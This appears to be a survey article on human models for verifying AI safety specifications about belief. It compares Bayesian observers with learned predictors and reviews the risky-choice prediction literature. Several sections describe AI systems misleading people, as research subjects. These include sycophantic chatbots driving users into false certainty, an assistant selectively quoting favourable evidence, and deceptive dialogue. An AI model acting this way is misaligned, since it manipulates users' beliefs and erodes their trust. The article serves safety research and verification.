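# Learned neural predictors of human judgment as alternatives to Bayesian observer models in safety verification

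## What is being verified, and why does it need a model of the human?

Safety verification is the attempt to establish, by proof or with a stated probability, that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers do this routinely for flight controllers and medical devices, and some researchers want to do it for AI systems too, including systems that talk to people. For those systems, the requirement may concern how the conversation affects the person. For example, an assistant should not talk its users into beliefs that the evidence does not support. Checking such a requirement takes some account of how people respond to what they read. This account is the human model, which represents the person in the safety argument.

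The usual formal model of the human is the Bayesian observer, an idealised person who holds a prior belief and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The alternative is a learned predictor, a neural network or other flexible model that researchers fit to records of what people chose, judged or believed. Learned predictors often forecast behaviour better than hand-built theories do, but a person who inspects one finds many numerical parameters and no stated reasons for its predictions. Whether a safety guarantee can be based on a learned predictor is an open question, and the answer depends first on what is being guaranteed.

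### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The framework and its vocabulary come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). The paper argues that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. The paper proposes giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

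The formal definition shows why the words "relative to the world model" matter. A policy π (the AI system) maps a history of observations and actions to a distribution over next actions. A world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The same AI system can therefore pass under one world model and fail under another. The AI system can be opaque, but m has to be trustworthy, so Dalrymple and colleagues want m to be interpretable if at all possible.

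Some specifications need no world model. For example, "Never quote a premium that differs from the insurer's price list" is a condition on the text alone, so a verifier can check it against the price list. A specification about the effects of the text does need a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and note that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. These include how the listener interprets the advice.

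They acknowledge that this part is hard. They rank world models from Level 0 (no model) to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3. They think it "dubious to presuppose" that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so modelers may have to give up some accuracy for interpretability, or the reverse. They suggest a nondeterministic world model, which lists ways a person might behave without ranking them by likelihood, and the verifier must check the specification against every one. This keeps the model interpretable, but a large enough set will include someone whom almost any useful message would mislead.

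Some safety guarantees in robotics depend on a model of a person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a robot that plans its path around a walking human using a probabilistic model of where the human will go. A parameter β represents how much to trust that model. The robot updates its estimate of β by Bayes' rule after each step it observes, so it becomes more cautious if the person makes an unexpected detour around a spill. This method relies on seeing where the person is, but an AI assistant cannot see what its user believes.

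Policy documents and funders have taken up the general programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that sound world models "remain challenging to construct". ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is backing a programme in the area with £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis document, Ammann describes the original aim, from early 2024, as showing that frontier AI can deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes work on modelling and verifying critical cyber and cyber-physical systems. A model of what a reader comes to believe is irrelevant to most such systems, so progress on them may not carry over to persuasion.

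### Specifications about effects on belief

An effect-based specification is a safety requirement on what an AI's output does to a person's beliefs or choices. It is far harder to check than a ban on a list of manipulative tactics, but tactics turn out to be a poor guide to effects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied 1,035 conversations between people and language models and found that existing frameworks could identify manipulative tactics, but that the tactics they identified did not correlate with how far the users' beliefs moved. It therefore recommends auditing the impact on belief.

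In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view by comparing five measures of deception with 20 human annotators' ratings of 60 dialogues. Three of the measures scored the speaker's utterances individually (how many were deceptive, how deceptive they were, and how many were false), and their correlations with the ratings were between 0.58 and 0.67. The two that tracked the listener's beliefs reached 0.74 and 0.79. The sample is small, and the "listener" was a language model whose beliefs another model reported, so the result is better evidence about what kind of thing to measure than about the exact correlations.

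The law has moved in the same direction, up to a point. The EU AI Act's *Chapter II* prohibits certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The effect is therefore enough without the objective, although the technique must still be of a listed kind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that a definition that includes intent requires someone to measure intent in a machine, while one that omits it risks covering too much. A specification written purely in terms of effects takes the second risk. It will flag a clumsy message along with a cunning one, which seems tolerable where the recipient loses the same money either way.

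An example will help to fix ideas. An assistant advises someone who is choosing an insurance plan and who wants to know whether the plan covers a certain treatment. The requirement is that no message may push the user's belief that the plan covers the treatment more than 0.10 above what the true evidence warrants. Write b(m) for the user's belief after message m, as a probability, and b* for the belief that the evidence warrants. The requirement is then

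b(m) − b* ≤ 0.10, for every message m that the assistant could send.

This specification is one-sided, since an assistant that talked the user out of a well-founded belief would pass. A fuller one would need a second clause. In the framework's terms, the message is the action, the user's belief is part of the state of the world, and the human model is the part of the world model that gives the rule for computing the new belief from the old belief and the message. Without the human model, b(m) has no value for the verifier to check.

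### The Bayesian observer

Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the user starts with a belief of 0.20 that the plan covers the treatment. The assistant quotes a policy clause of a kind found in 60 per cent of plans that cover the treatment and 20 per cent of plans that do not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the posterior probability is 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. If the clause is the only relevant evidence and the prior was reasonable, then 0.43 is also the belief the evidence warrants, and the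 specification allows the assistant to raise the user's belief to about 0.53. An overly favourable paraphrase would violate the specification if it led the user to treat the clause as having a likelihood ratio above about 4.5.

This model is useful to a verifier because it has few parameters and each has a clear meaning. The same is true of slightly richer versions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses one as a benchmark for how people revise their opinion of an AI system's accuracy. The benchmark has two parameters: the accuracy p that a person expects at the outset, and the number S of past observations that this expectation counts as. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the benchmark belief is (Sp + c)/(S + c + f). With p = 0.5 and S = 10, one correct answer raises the belief to 6/11, about 0.55. An auditor who doubts that S should be 10 can try 3 or 50, and will understand both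 what the change means and how to interpret the result.

In the insurance example, the Bayesian observer both describes the user and sets the standard for the user's belief, but the two can differ when the user is wrong about where the evidence comes from. Suppose the policy has two relevant clauses, each of which independently reads favourably with probability 0.6 if the plan covers the treatment and 0.2 if it does not. One reads favourably and the other unfavourably. The favourable clause has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the unfavourable clause 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so with prior odds of 0.25 the two together warrant odds of 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375, a belief of about 0.27. The assistant quotes only the favourable clause, word for word. A user who thinks it picked a clause at random arrives at a belief of 0.43, which is 0.16 too high, so the assistant has violated the specification without saying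 anything false. A user who knows that the assistant always quotes a favourable clause if it can find one gives the quotation less weight, because such a clause is available with probability 0.84 if the plan covers the treatment and 0.36 if it does not. That ratio of 2.33 leads to a belief of 0.37, which is just inside the limit. Whether the assistant meets the specification therefore depends on an assumption about how the user thinks it chooses what to quote, and the model states that assumption explicitly, so others can dispute it.

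Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this kind of analysis to whole conversations. Their simulated user starts undecided about a yes-or-no question and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot then responds about one of two pieces of data. With probability π, it gives the response that will most strengthen the user's stated opinion, whether or not that response is true; otherwise, it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the false answer. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common even at π = 0.1 and happened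 in half the conversations at π = 1. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user that it might be sycophantic each lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

They describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how robust real people could be. If that is right, it cuts awkwardly for verification. A demonstration that an ideal Bayesian gets misled is bad news about people, whereas a proof that an ideal Bayesian stays safe is no particular reassurance about them. (Nor is the bound strict. Someone who barely revises beliefs at all is harder to delude than a Bayesian, as well as harder to inform.)

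There is some evidence that people go wrong in the way the model predicts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, considered a chatbot that generates examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user has just proposed, while the user assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world. They proved that the first such exchange leaves beliefs unchanged on average over users and examples, but argued that an individual user grows steadily more confident. They then asked 557 people to discover a rule governing triples of numbers with a chatbot's help. Of those who saw random triples that obeyed the rule, 29.5 per cent found it, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 and 8.4 per cent of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. This pattern fits the Bayesian account. However, the experiment recorded whether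 people found the rule and how sure they were, and a model can get that pattern right while being far off on any particular number, so the result does not show that the model's predictions would fall within a tolerance of 0.10.

There are grounds to doubt the numerical accuracy of Bayesian models of people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which also takes Bayesian updating as its benchmark, cites decades of research showing that people depart from it by overreacting to salient news, anchoring on first impressions, and sometimes hardly changing their beliefs. These departures have more than marginal effects. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) draws on the economic theory of persuasion, in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver, and points out that the sender's best strategy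 depends in general on how the receiver updates. A system optimised for one assumed updating rule therefore has no general guarantee of being optimal for people who follow different ones. That result concerns how well the sender does, but a guarantee about the receiver's safety also depends on the human model, since b(m) changes whenever the rule does.

### The learned predictor

A learned predictor is a function f that takes a message m and a context c and returns a probability distribution over responses. The context might include what the user has already read, what they asked, and anything else known about them. The response might be a rating of how likely the plan is to cover the treatment, or the decision to buy. Training adjusts the parameters of f to make the responses that people actually gave as probable as possible. Some predictors cover only one kind of choice, while others, such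 as the language model Centaur, are meant to cover many kinds of psychological task.

This definition does not assume that the human is rational. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is similarly general. It is a theoretical study of AI systems that learn from the feedback of people who see only part of what the system did. Its core theory allows the human's belief, given what they observed, to be any probability distribution. The Bayesian posterior is a special case, useful for showing what follows under generous assumptions about the human. One can think of a learned predictor as an attempt to estimate the function from observations to beliefs using data.

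People's records show what they did, but the specification is about what they believe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, faced the same problem with preferences. Their network takes the lists of items a recommender has shown a user, together with the user's choices, and outputs a distribution over the user's next preferences. A fixed rule, which they assume rather than learn, turns preferences into probabilities of choosing each item, and they train the network to make the observed choices likely. They can then simulate how a user would respond to a new recommender before deploying it. In their tests, the network predicted preference shifts almost as well as predictions made using the true dynamics. However, those dynamics were known only because the users were simulated.

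Learned predictors appeal to verifiers because of their accuracy. If people reliably read too much into a certain kind of clause, a network with enough data can learn to predict this even if no one has identified the habit. But replacing a Bayesian observer model with a learned predictor means moving from roughly Level 3 to roughly Level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. The resulting opacity is not the only drawback.

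### Where would the 0.43 come from?

Suppose the predictor forecasts that a message will produce an average belief of 0.60. Whether the assistant has broken the rule depends on the warranted belief. If the warranted belief is 0.43, the excess is 0.17 and the assistant has broken the rule, but if it is 0.55, the assistant has not. More data would make the forecast more reliable but would not reveal the warranted belief. A Bayesian observer model computes both the predicted belief, b(m), and the warranted belief, b*, while a learned predictor of human judgment computes only b(m).

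Carroll and colleagues faced this problem because their network could predict how preferences would shift but not whether the shift was objectionable. They added a separate list of "safe shifts". The main candidate was how preferences would drift if the recommender chose items at random. They then measured how much more engagement a recommender's items earned under the preferences it had induced than under the safe ones. By that metric, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one. They acknowledge that no such list will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless systems.

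Beliefs can also be measured against a baseline of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked to a language model with people who read flip cards, and reports the change in belief as an odds ratio between the groups. This comparison is useful for isolating what the AI added, but it fails as a definition of warrant because people also misread plain text. If users who read the policy themselves typically end up at 0.60, that is the baseline, and an assistant that takes them to 0.70 is within its allowance even though the evidence supports 0.43.

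One could also measure beliefs against the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues do this with belief misalignment, the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts after the conversation minus the distance before it. They have good reason to, because measuring only how far beliefs moved does not distinguish teaching from misleading. But true belief is not the same as warranted belief. Suppose the plan does not cover the treatment. An assistant that honestly quotes the only relevant clause, and so moves the user's belief in coverage from 0.20 to 0.43, increases the distance from the truth by 0.23 and looks deceptive. If the plan does cover the treatment, an assistant that wildly exaggerates the clause and leaves the user at 0.95 appears to have taught the user well.

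*BASIL* (2025) offers another possibility, so far tried on language models but not on people. It elicits an agent's own beliefs, works out what a consistent reasoner with those beliefs would conclude, and counts any further movement towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. This can be done without knowing the right answer. The insurance buyer would be asked how likely coverage seemed beforehand and how strong the evidence from such a clause would be. A buyer who gave a probability of 0.20 and a likelihood ratio of 3 would get a standard of 0.43, and one who overestimated how much such clauses prove would get a higher standard. Consistency is easier to check than warrant, but it is a weaker requirement than the one in the specification.

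The most promising arrangement seems to be for the predictor to supply b(m) and a Bayesian calculation to supply b*. Bayes' rule then no longer describes how anyone reasons, and its inputs become claims about insurance plans, which a survey of policies could support, instead of claims about what the user thinks. Someone still has to choose those inputs, and the choice affects how hard the assistant may push. If half of all comparable plans cover the treatment, the user's initial 0.20 was too low; a prior of 0.50 and a likelihood ratio of 3 give 0.75, which permits the assistant to push a good deal harder. Behavioural data cannot settle whether the standard should start from the user's prior or a better one, because that depends on what the requirement is for.

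### Measures of fit

Because the standard comes from elsewhere, the predictor only has to forecast people's responses, and researchers can score it on how accurately it does so. For choices, they commonly use the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better. A choice adds 0.22 to the total being averaged when p is 0.8, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For ratings and proportions, the usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and observation. A forecast of 0.43 where users average 0.60 contributes 0.17², or about 0.029.

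Either score means little on the training data, since a flexible enough network can memorise them. Researchers therefore reserve some data, called held-out data, only for testing. They also need to know the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given the variability in human responses. People respond differently to the same message, and the same person may respond differently tomorrow, so even a perfect model would make errors. If half of the users buy the plan after a certain message and half do not, and nothing in the context distinguishes them, then no model can get below 0.69 on that message, and a network that scores 0.70 can barely improve.

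All of these are averages over inputs someone happened to collect, but the insurance requirement covers every message the assistant could send. A safety argument requires fidelity, a close match between the model's predictions and real people over the inputs that matter. A good held-out score is evidence of fidelity to the extent that the held-out inputs resemble the inputs that matter.

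## How well do networks trained on one kind of choice predict people?

Researchers have compared hand-built theories with learned predictors most thoroughly on risky choice, in which a person chooses between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, such as $10 for certain or a coin toss for $25. Each problem can be written as a short list of numbers, the theories go back almost 300 years, and experimenters can collect thousands of choices cheaply. Participants usually see the probabilities on the screen, whereas someone buying insurance, which is also a risky choice, first has to work out from a text what the plan covers. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how people form beliefs, but much better evidence about how a predictor's accuracy depends on the amount of data, the source of the data, and the theory built into the predictor.

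In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) set two criteria for a model of human decisions. It should predict accurately in the setting at hand and generalise to any other setting where the engineer needs a prediction. In their account, the field has tended to improve on one criterion by getting worse on the other, and a safety argument needs a model that meets both.

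### The 2015 competition

Expected utility theory values a gamble at Σ p·u(x), the sum of the utility u(x) of each payoff x multiplied by its probability p. A rational chooser takes the gamble with the higher total. The theory applies to any gamble, but people systematically violate it. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, instead values a gamble at Σ π(p)·v(x), where v can treat losses differently from gains and π can overweight small probabilities.

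A more recent theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), drops the weighting function. It assumes that people estimate each gamble's expected value and also imagine a few outcomes of each, in ways that are partly biased. A simulated person chooses gamble A if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0,

where BEV is the best estimate of a gamble's expected value, ST is the average of the imagined outcomes, and e is random noise. The biases are pessimism, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret. BEAST simulates 4,000 such people, who differ in how strong these tendencies are, and predicts the proportion who will choose each gamble.

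These models describe how people choose, not how they revise beliefs, so none of them is a Bayesian observer model. But like Bayesian observer models, they have few parameters with stated meanings, so how they compare with neural networks is relevant to a verifier choosing between the two approaches.

In 2015 Erev and colleagues, who had developed BEAST, ran an open competition. Entrants saw what proportion of people chose each gamble in 90 pairs and had to predict the proportions for new pairs. Entries were scored by mean squared error, which researchers in this field usually multiply by 100. On that scale, an error of 1 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points, because 0.10² is 0.01.

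Off-the-shelf machine learning did badly. Given only the numbers describing the gambles, a standard neural network had an error of 7.39, a typical miss of 27 points, and the best of the other common methods had an error of 5.52. BEAST, which the organisers had published as a baseline, had an error of 0.99. The winning entry, a small modification of BEAST with no machine learning, had an error of 0.88. No version of prospect theory reached the top ten, even though the organisers had deliberately included problems that show the regularities it was built to explain. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* treats this as evidence that a research community can keep to one restricted set of assumptions for decades while others predict better.

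The networks lost because they had too little training data. As Ho and Griffiths point out, each pair of gambles takes 11 numbers to describe, and 90 examples are very few for a flexible model with that many inputs. Such a model can fit the 90 examples in many ways, most of which give wrong predictions for other gambles. A theory with the right assumptions rules out many of those fits before it sees any data. The same reasoning implies that the networks should catch up once they have enough data.

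### Pretraining on a psychological theory

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) got around the shortage of human data by first training a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions on about 100,000 newly generated gamble problems. This step needs no human participants, so the training set can be as large as computing power allows. They then fine-tuned the network on the small set of real choices, making very small updates so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST. The final network takes only the raw description of the gambles as input and runs without BEAST.

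The network's error on the 2015 test problems was 0.53, against 0.70 for the best earlier method, which combined BEAST with machine learning. On a second competition, held in 2018, the same method had an error of 0.48, against 0.57 for the winning entry. Bourgin and colleagues caution that the test sets were small, and that BEAST's score varied widely when they repeatedly drew samples the size of the 2018 training set from a larger collection. The test answers were also already public, and a test set becomes less reliable when researchers consult it repeatedly.

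The method works with any theory that can generate predictions, so a Bayesian model could replace BEAST as the source of the simulated data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the method to text with a version for language models, which are pretrained on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST and fine-tuned on choices between lotteries described in words. Text is closer to what an insurance assistant produces, but describing a lottery is still very different from trying to sell one.

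To test whether the theory still helps when human data are plentiful, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, then the largest public dataset of risky choices. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. An average of 16 people answered each problem, so the recorded proportions are noisy estimates.

Researchers trained one network from scratch and another that had first learned from BEAST, giving both an increasing share of the choices13k training data. With 1 per cent of the data, the smallest share, the error was 3.9 for the network trained from scratch and 1.6 for the pretrained one. With all the data, the errors were 0.947 and 0.945. Pretraining greatly reduced the amount of data needed but had a negligible effect on final accuracy.

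### Theories as network architectures

When a network predicts well without theory, psychologists can't easily tell what it has found. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tried to address this problem by building theories into the structure of the networks. They call the resulting models differentiable decision theories. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a small change in any parameter affects the prediction, so the usual training methods can search a whole class of theories for the best one.

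They used 9,831 gamble pairs from the project. In each run they trained on about 9,000 of these and tested on the remaining thousand or so, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. In the more constrained models, each gamble receives a value V, and the predicted probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(η·V(A)) / [exp(η·V(A)) + exp(η·V(B))],

where η sets how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. The models differ in how they compute V.

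The simplest model has the form of expected utility theory, V = Σ p·u(x). Economists normally choose a formula for u and estimate one or two parameters, but Peterson and colleagues let a small network learn the whole curve. This "neural expected utility" model predicted people's choices better than every utility formula they compared it with, and needed only a quarter of the data to do so. The learned curve looked much as theorists had supposed, with each additional dollar worth a little less than the one before and losses treated differently from gains.

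Preference accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the model and the majority of people favoured the same gamble. It was 81.41 per cent for neural expected utility. Adding a second network to learn how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory, raised it to 82.33 per cent.

In the next relaxation, a network can compute V as any function of all of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities, so V need not be a sum. This reduced the prediction error by more than the move from expected utility to prospect theory had. The last step removes V and uses a single network that receives both gambles and outputs P(A) directly, so the attractiveness of one gamble can depend on what the other offers. This "context-dependent" network achieved the largest improvement, with a preference accuracy of 84.81 per cent.

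Each class of models includes the simpler ones as special cases, so each step tests an assumption. Giving the network both gambles at once improved its predictions on unseen problems. This would not have happened if people valued each gamble separately, so evidently they do not, at least in this dataset. The score of an unconstrained network alone could not have supported that conclusion.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for a model that was easier to interpret and predicted choices as well. They compared the context-dependent network with the classic theories and found that the two differed most on pairs that set likely losses against high uncertainty and pairs in which one gamble is plainly better than the other. Their new model, the mixture of theories, contains two utility curves and two probability-weighting curves. For each problem, two further networks take both gambles as input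 and set how much of each curve to use. If one gamble is plainly better, the model instead predicts a fixed proportion learned from the data.

The mixture had a preference accuracy of 84.15 per cent, and by mean squared error it predicted new problems about as well as the unconstrained network, with less training data. An auditor can plot its four curves, which have recognisable shapes. The two utility curves are a symmetric one and one that gives losses extra weight, and the two weighting curves are a straight line and one that exaggerates small probabilities. The networks that select between the curves are harder to audit, although Peterson and colleagues found that the choice of utility curve depended mostly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs varied.

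Neural expected utility, a theory with one learned curve, is only 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the best network, so it already captures most of what that network gets right about the direction of people's choices. Preference accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a prediction that 51 per cent will choose A counts as correct even if 95 per cent do. All these figures concern proportions of a group, but Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants. Its mean squared error on those participants' decisions that it had not been trained on was 0.058 (5.8 on the scale used above), compared with 0.063 (6.3) for prospect theory. The mixture was therefore still typically off by about 24 percentage points for any one person.

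The best kind of model can depend on how much data the modeller has. At the scale of earlier experiments, theories by human researchers tended to outperform the learned models, but with thousands of problems the learned models did better. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, outperformed the original on small samples but did slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may be so simple because their datasets were small.

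### Laboratory students and online workers

A network trained on choices13k should also predict the much smaller laboratory datasets if choices13k reflects how people in general choose between gambles. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They trained several kinds of model on either the 2015 laboratory data or choices13k, and tested each on both. The 2015 data alone were too few to train a neural network, so they first trained that network on choices simulated by BEAST. Another kind of model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and they gave it some inputs derived from psychological theory. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems held out of training.

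| Model | Data it learned from | Error on laboratory test set | Error on online test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network, pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network with decision noise | Laboratory, plus two parameters from online data | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Random forest | Online | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Network, pretrained on BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
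| Network without pretraining | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The laboratory network is the most accurate model in the table on laboratory problems and the least accurate on online problems, where its typical error is 17 points instead of 7. A verifier who had only the laboratory test set would have chosen this network over BEAST and the random forest, with no warning that it would predict online choices poorly.

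The error of the online network without pretraining rises less when it is tested on the laboratory data, from 1.30 to 1.94. This is probably because its predictions stay closer to 50 per cent, and such predictions are seldom very wrong. The pretrained version does better still, with an error of 1.38, but it has an advantage. BEAST's parameters came from the 2015 laboratory data, so a network that has learned from BEAST already contains some information about the laboratory participants.

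Each network predicted unseen problems from its own dataset well, so ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data, does not explain these results. The participants in the two studies had behaved differently. To find out how, Thomas and colleagues ran a laboratory-trained and an online-trained network on all the choices13k problems and looked for features of the gambles that predicted where the two networks disagreed. The raw payoffs and probabilities accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in the disagreement. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49 per cent, and adding features from psychological theory raised it to 58 per cent.

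One of the most informative features was stochastic dominance. A gamble dominates another if, for any amount of money, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that much, and for some amount a better one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of these two gambles:

- A pays $12 with probability 0.05, $14 with probability 0.05, and $96 with probability 0.90.
- B pays $12 with probability 0.10, $90 with probability 0.05, and $96 with probability 0.85.

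Gamble A dominates gamble B because it has a higher chance of paying at least $14 (0.95 against 0.90) and at least $96 (0.90 against 0.85), and its chance of paying at least any other amount is never lower. Neither liking nor disliking risk is therefore a reason to choose B. In the laboratory, the proportion of people choosing the dominant gamble was between 0.84 and 1.00 for 95 per cent of such problems. Online, the corresponding range was 0.62 to 0.97.

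Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose in the same way as the laboratory participants, but with more noise. Their decision-noise model takes the laboratory network's prediction p and multiplies its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a factor f below 1, which pulls the prediction towards one half. It then assumes that a fraction of participants guess at random. The values that best fit the online data were f = 0.62 and 27.6 per cent guessing. If the laboratory network predicts that 95 per cent will choose A, scaling the log-odds lowers this to about 86 per cent, and including the guessers lowers it to about 76 per cent.

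With these two numbers, the laboratory network's error on the online test set falls from 2.77 to 1.53. That closes 84 per cent of the gap to the online network without pretraining, or 70 per cent of the gap to the pretrained one. This is a large improvement for two parameters, but they came from the online data, so nobody could have made the correction before collecting those data. The correction also makes the network much worse at its original purpose, raising its error on the laboratory test set from 0.53 to 1.43. To use it, a verifier would need to know which kind of population the assistant's users belong to and have behavioural data from them.

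The noise account also does not establish a cause. The laboratory participants were students at two Israeli institutions who made 750 decisions each and earned an average of 45 shekels. The online participants were American workers who made 200 decisions for $0.75 and a small bonus. Any of these differences could matter, and Thomas and colleagues do not claim that the laboratory participants were the better sample. They cite evidence that laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions too, and that online workers did better than laboratory participants on one test of attention. Researchers developing a theory of decision-making can model guessing and subtract it, but a safety guarantee is supposed to protect users who skim the policy and pay only partial attention to the answer.

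Thomas and colleagues also analyzed the disagreement between the two networks with SHAP, a standard method that explains a model's output by assigning a share of it to each input. The results were hard to interpret and did not readily recover the psychological features. The researchers found the dominance effect because they knew to look for it from decades of work on dominance in economics and psychology.

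### Theory inside the learned model

Besides serving as a competitor or a source of training data, the theory can be an input to a learned model. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019; preprint last updated in 2024) describes BEAST-GB, which won the 2018 competition. The model uses gradient boosting (GB), which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs are the description of the gambles, some simple comparisons between them, several features based on the psychological assumptions behind BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction.

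The competition was a fairer test than most because nobody could tune a model to the answers. The organisers released data on 210 problems, then several months later drew 60 new problems and collected people's choices on them. Entrants submitted 20 models by the deadline. All but one used some behavioural theory, and seven, including the winner, combined theory with machine learning.

Plonsky and colleagues report how complete the model is, meaning how much of the predictable variation in people's choices it captures:

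completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_irreducible).

Here E_random is the error of random guessing, E_model is the model's error, and E_irreducible is the error at the estimated noise ceiling. BEAST-GB had a completeness of 92.6 per cent on the competition's test set. When Plonsky and colleagues removed BEAST's prediction from the inputs and retrained the model, its error more than doubled and its completeness fell to 82.8 per cent.

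Which theory the hybrid used mattered as much as whether it used one. On the problems with fully stated probabilities and no feedback, the hybrid with BEAST's prediction was 90 per cent complete. Replacing that prediction with the next best theory's, a version of cumulative prospect theory, reduced completeness to 67 per cent. A predictor for the insurance case could similarly take a Bayesian observer's forecast of the user's belief as an input, but the drop to 67 per cent suggests that the forecast would have to be good to help much.

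On choices13k, BEAST-GB was 96.2 per cent complete, with an error of 0.842. The context-dependent network of Peterson and colleagues had an error of 1.13 after training on about 9,000 problems. BEAST-GB reached 1.11 after training on 176, about 2 per cent as many. The unconstrained network did better in 2021 than theories used alone, but BEAST-GB, which uses both theory and data, did better than either.

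But with the whole training set, removing BEAST's prediction raised the error only from 0.842 to 0.856, which was not statistically significant. Bourgin and colleagues found the same pattern with pretraining. Theory helps a great deal when data on people's responses are scarce, but its explicit forecasts become nearly redundant when the data are abundant and come from the same source as the test. (The redundancy is not complete, since the model without BEAST's prediction still had other inputs that Plonsky and colleagues had designed with BEAST's assumptions in mind.) Data on how people respond to an AI assistant's messages will be scarce for most products and most kinds of message, so theory will often help a verifier.

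In the journal version of the paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) also report that BEAST-GB generalises well to experimental contexts absent from its training data, and that it improves on BEAST even where BEAST alone does poorly. This is encouraging for hybrid models, but the contexts were all experiments in which people choose between lotteries. The result does not extend to situations where an adviser gains from the person's choice.

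### New people or new problems

A predictor can be applied to new people, new problems, or both. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) designed a study that can distinguish the effect of new people from the effect of new problems. Their data were certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given lottery. The data came from many separate groups of participants, not all of which saw the same lotteries. They compared expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the responses to similar lotteries.

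Their procedure is simple enough to apply to almost any human model. They fit the model to some subject pools, measure its error on each of the others, and repeat this for many choices of training pools. The spread of the errors gives a forecast interval for the error on an untested pool. Because some pools are inherently harder to predict, they divide each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieves when fitted directly to the target pool. A ratio of 1 means that the model, though fitted to other people, did as well as the best method fitted to the target pool.

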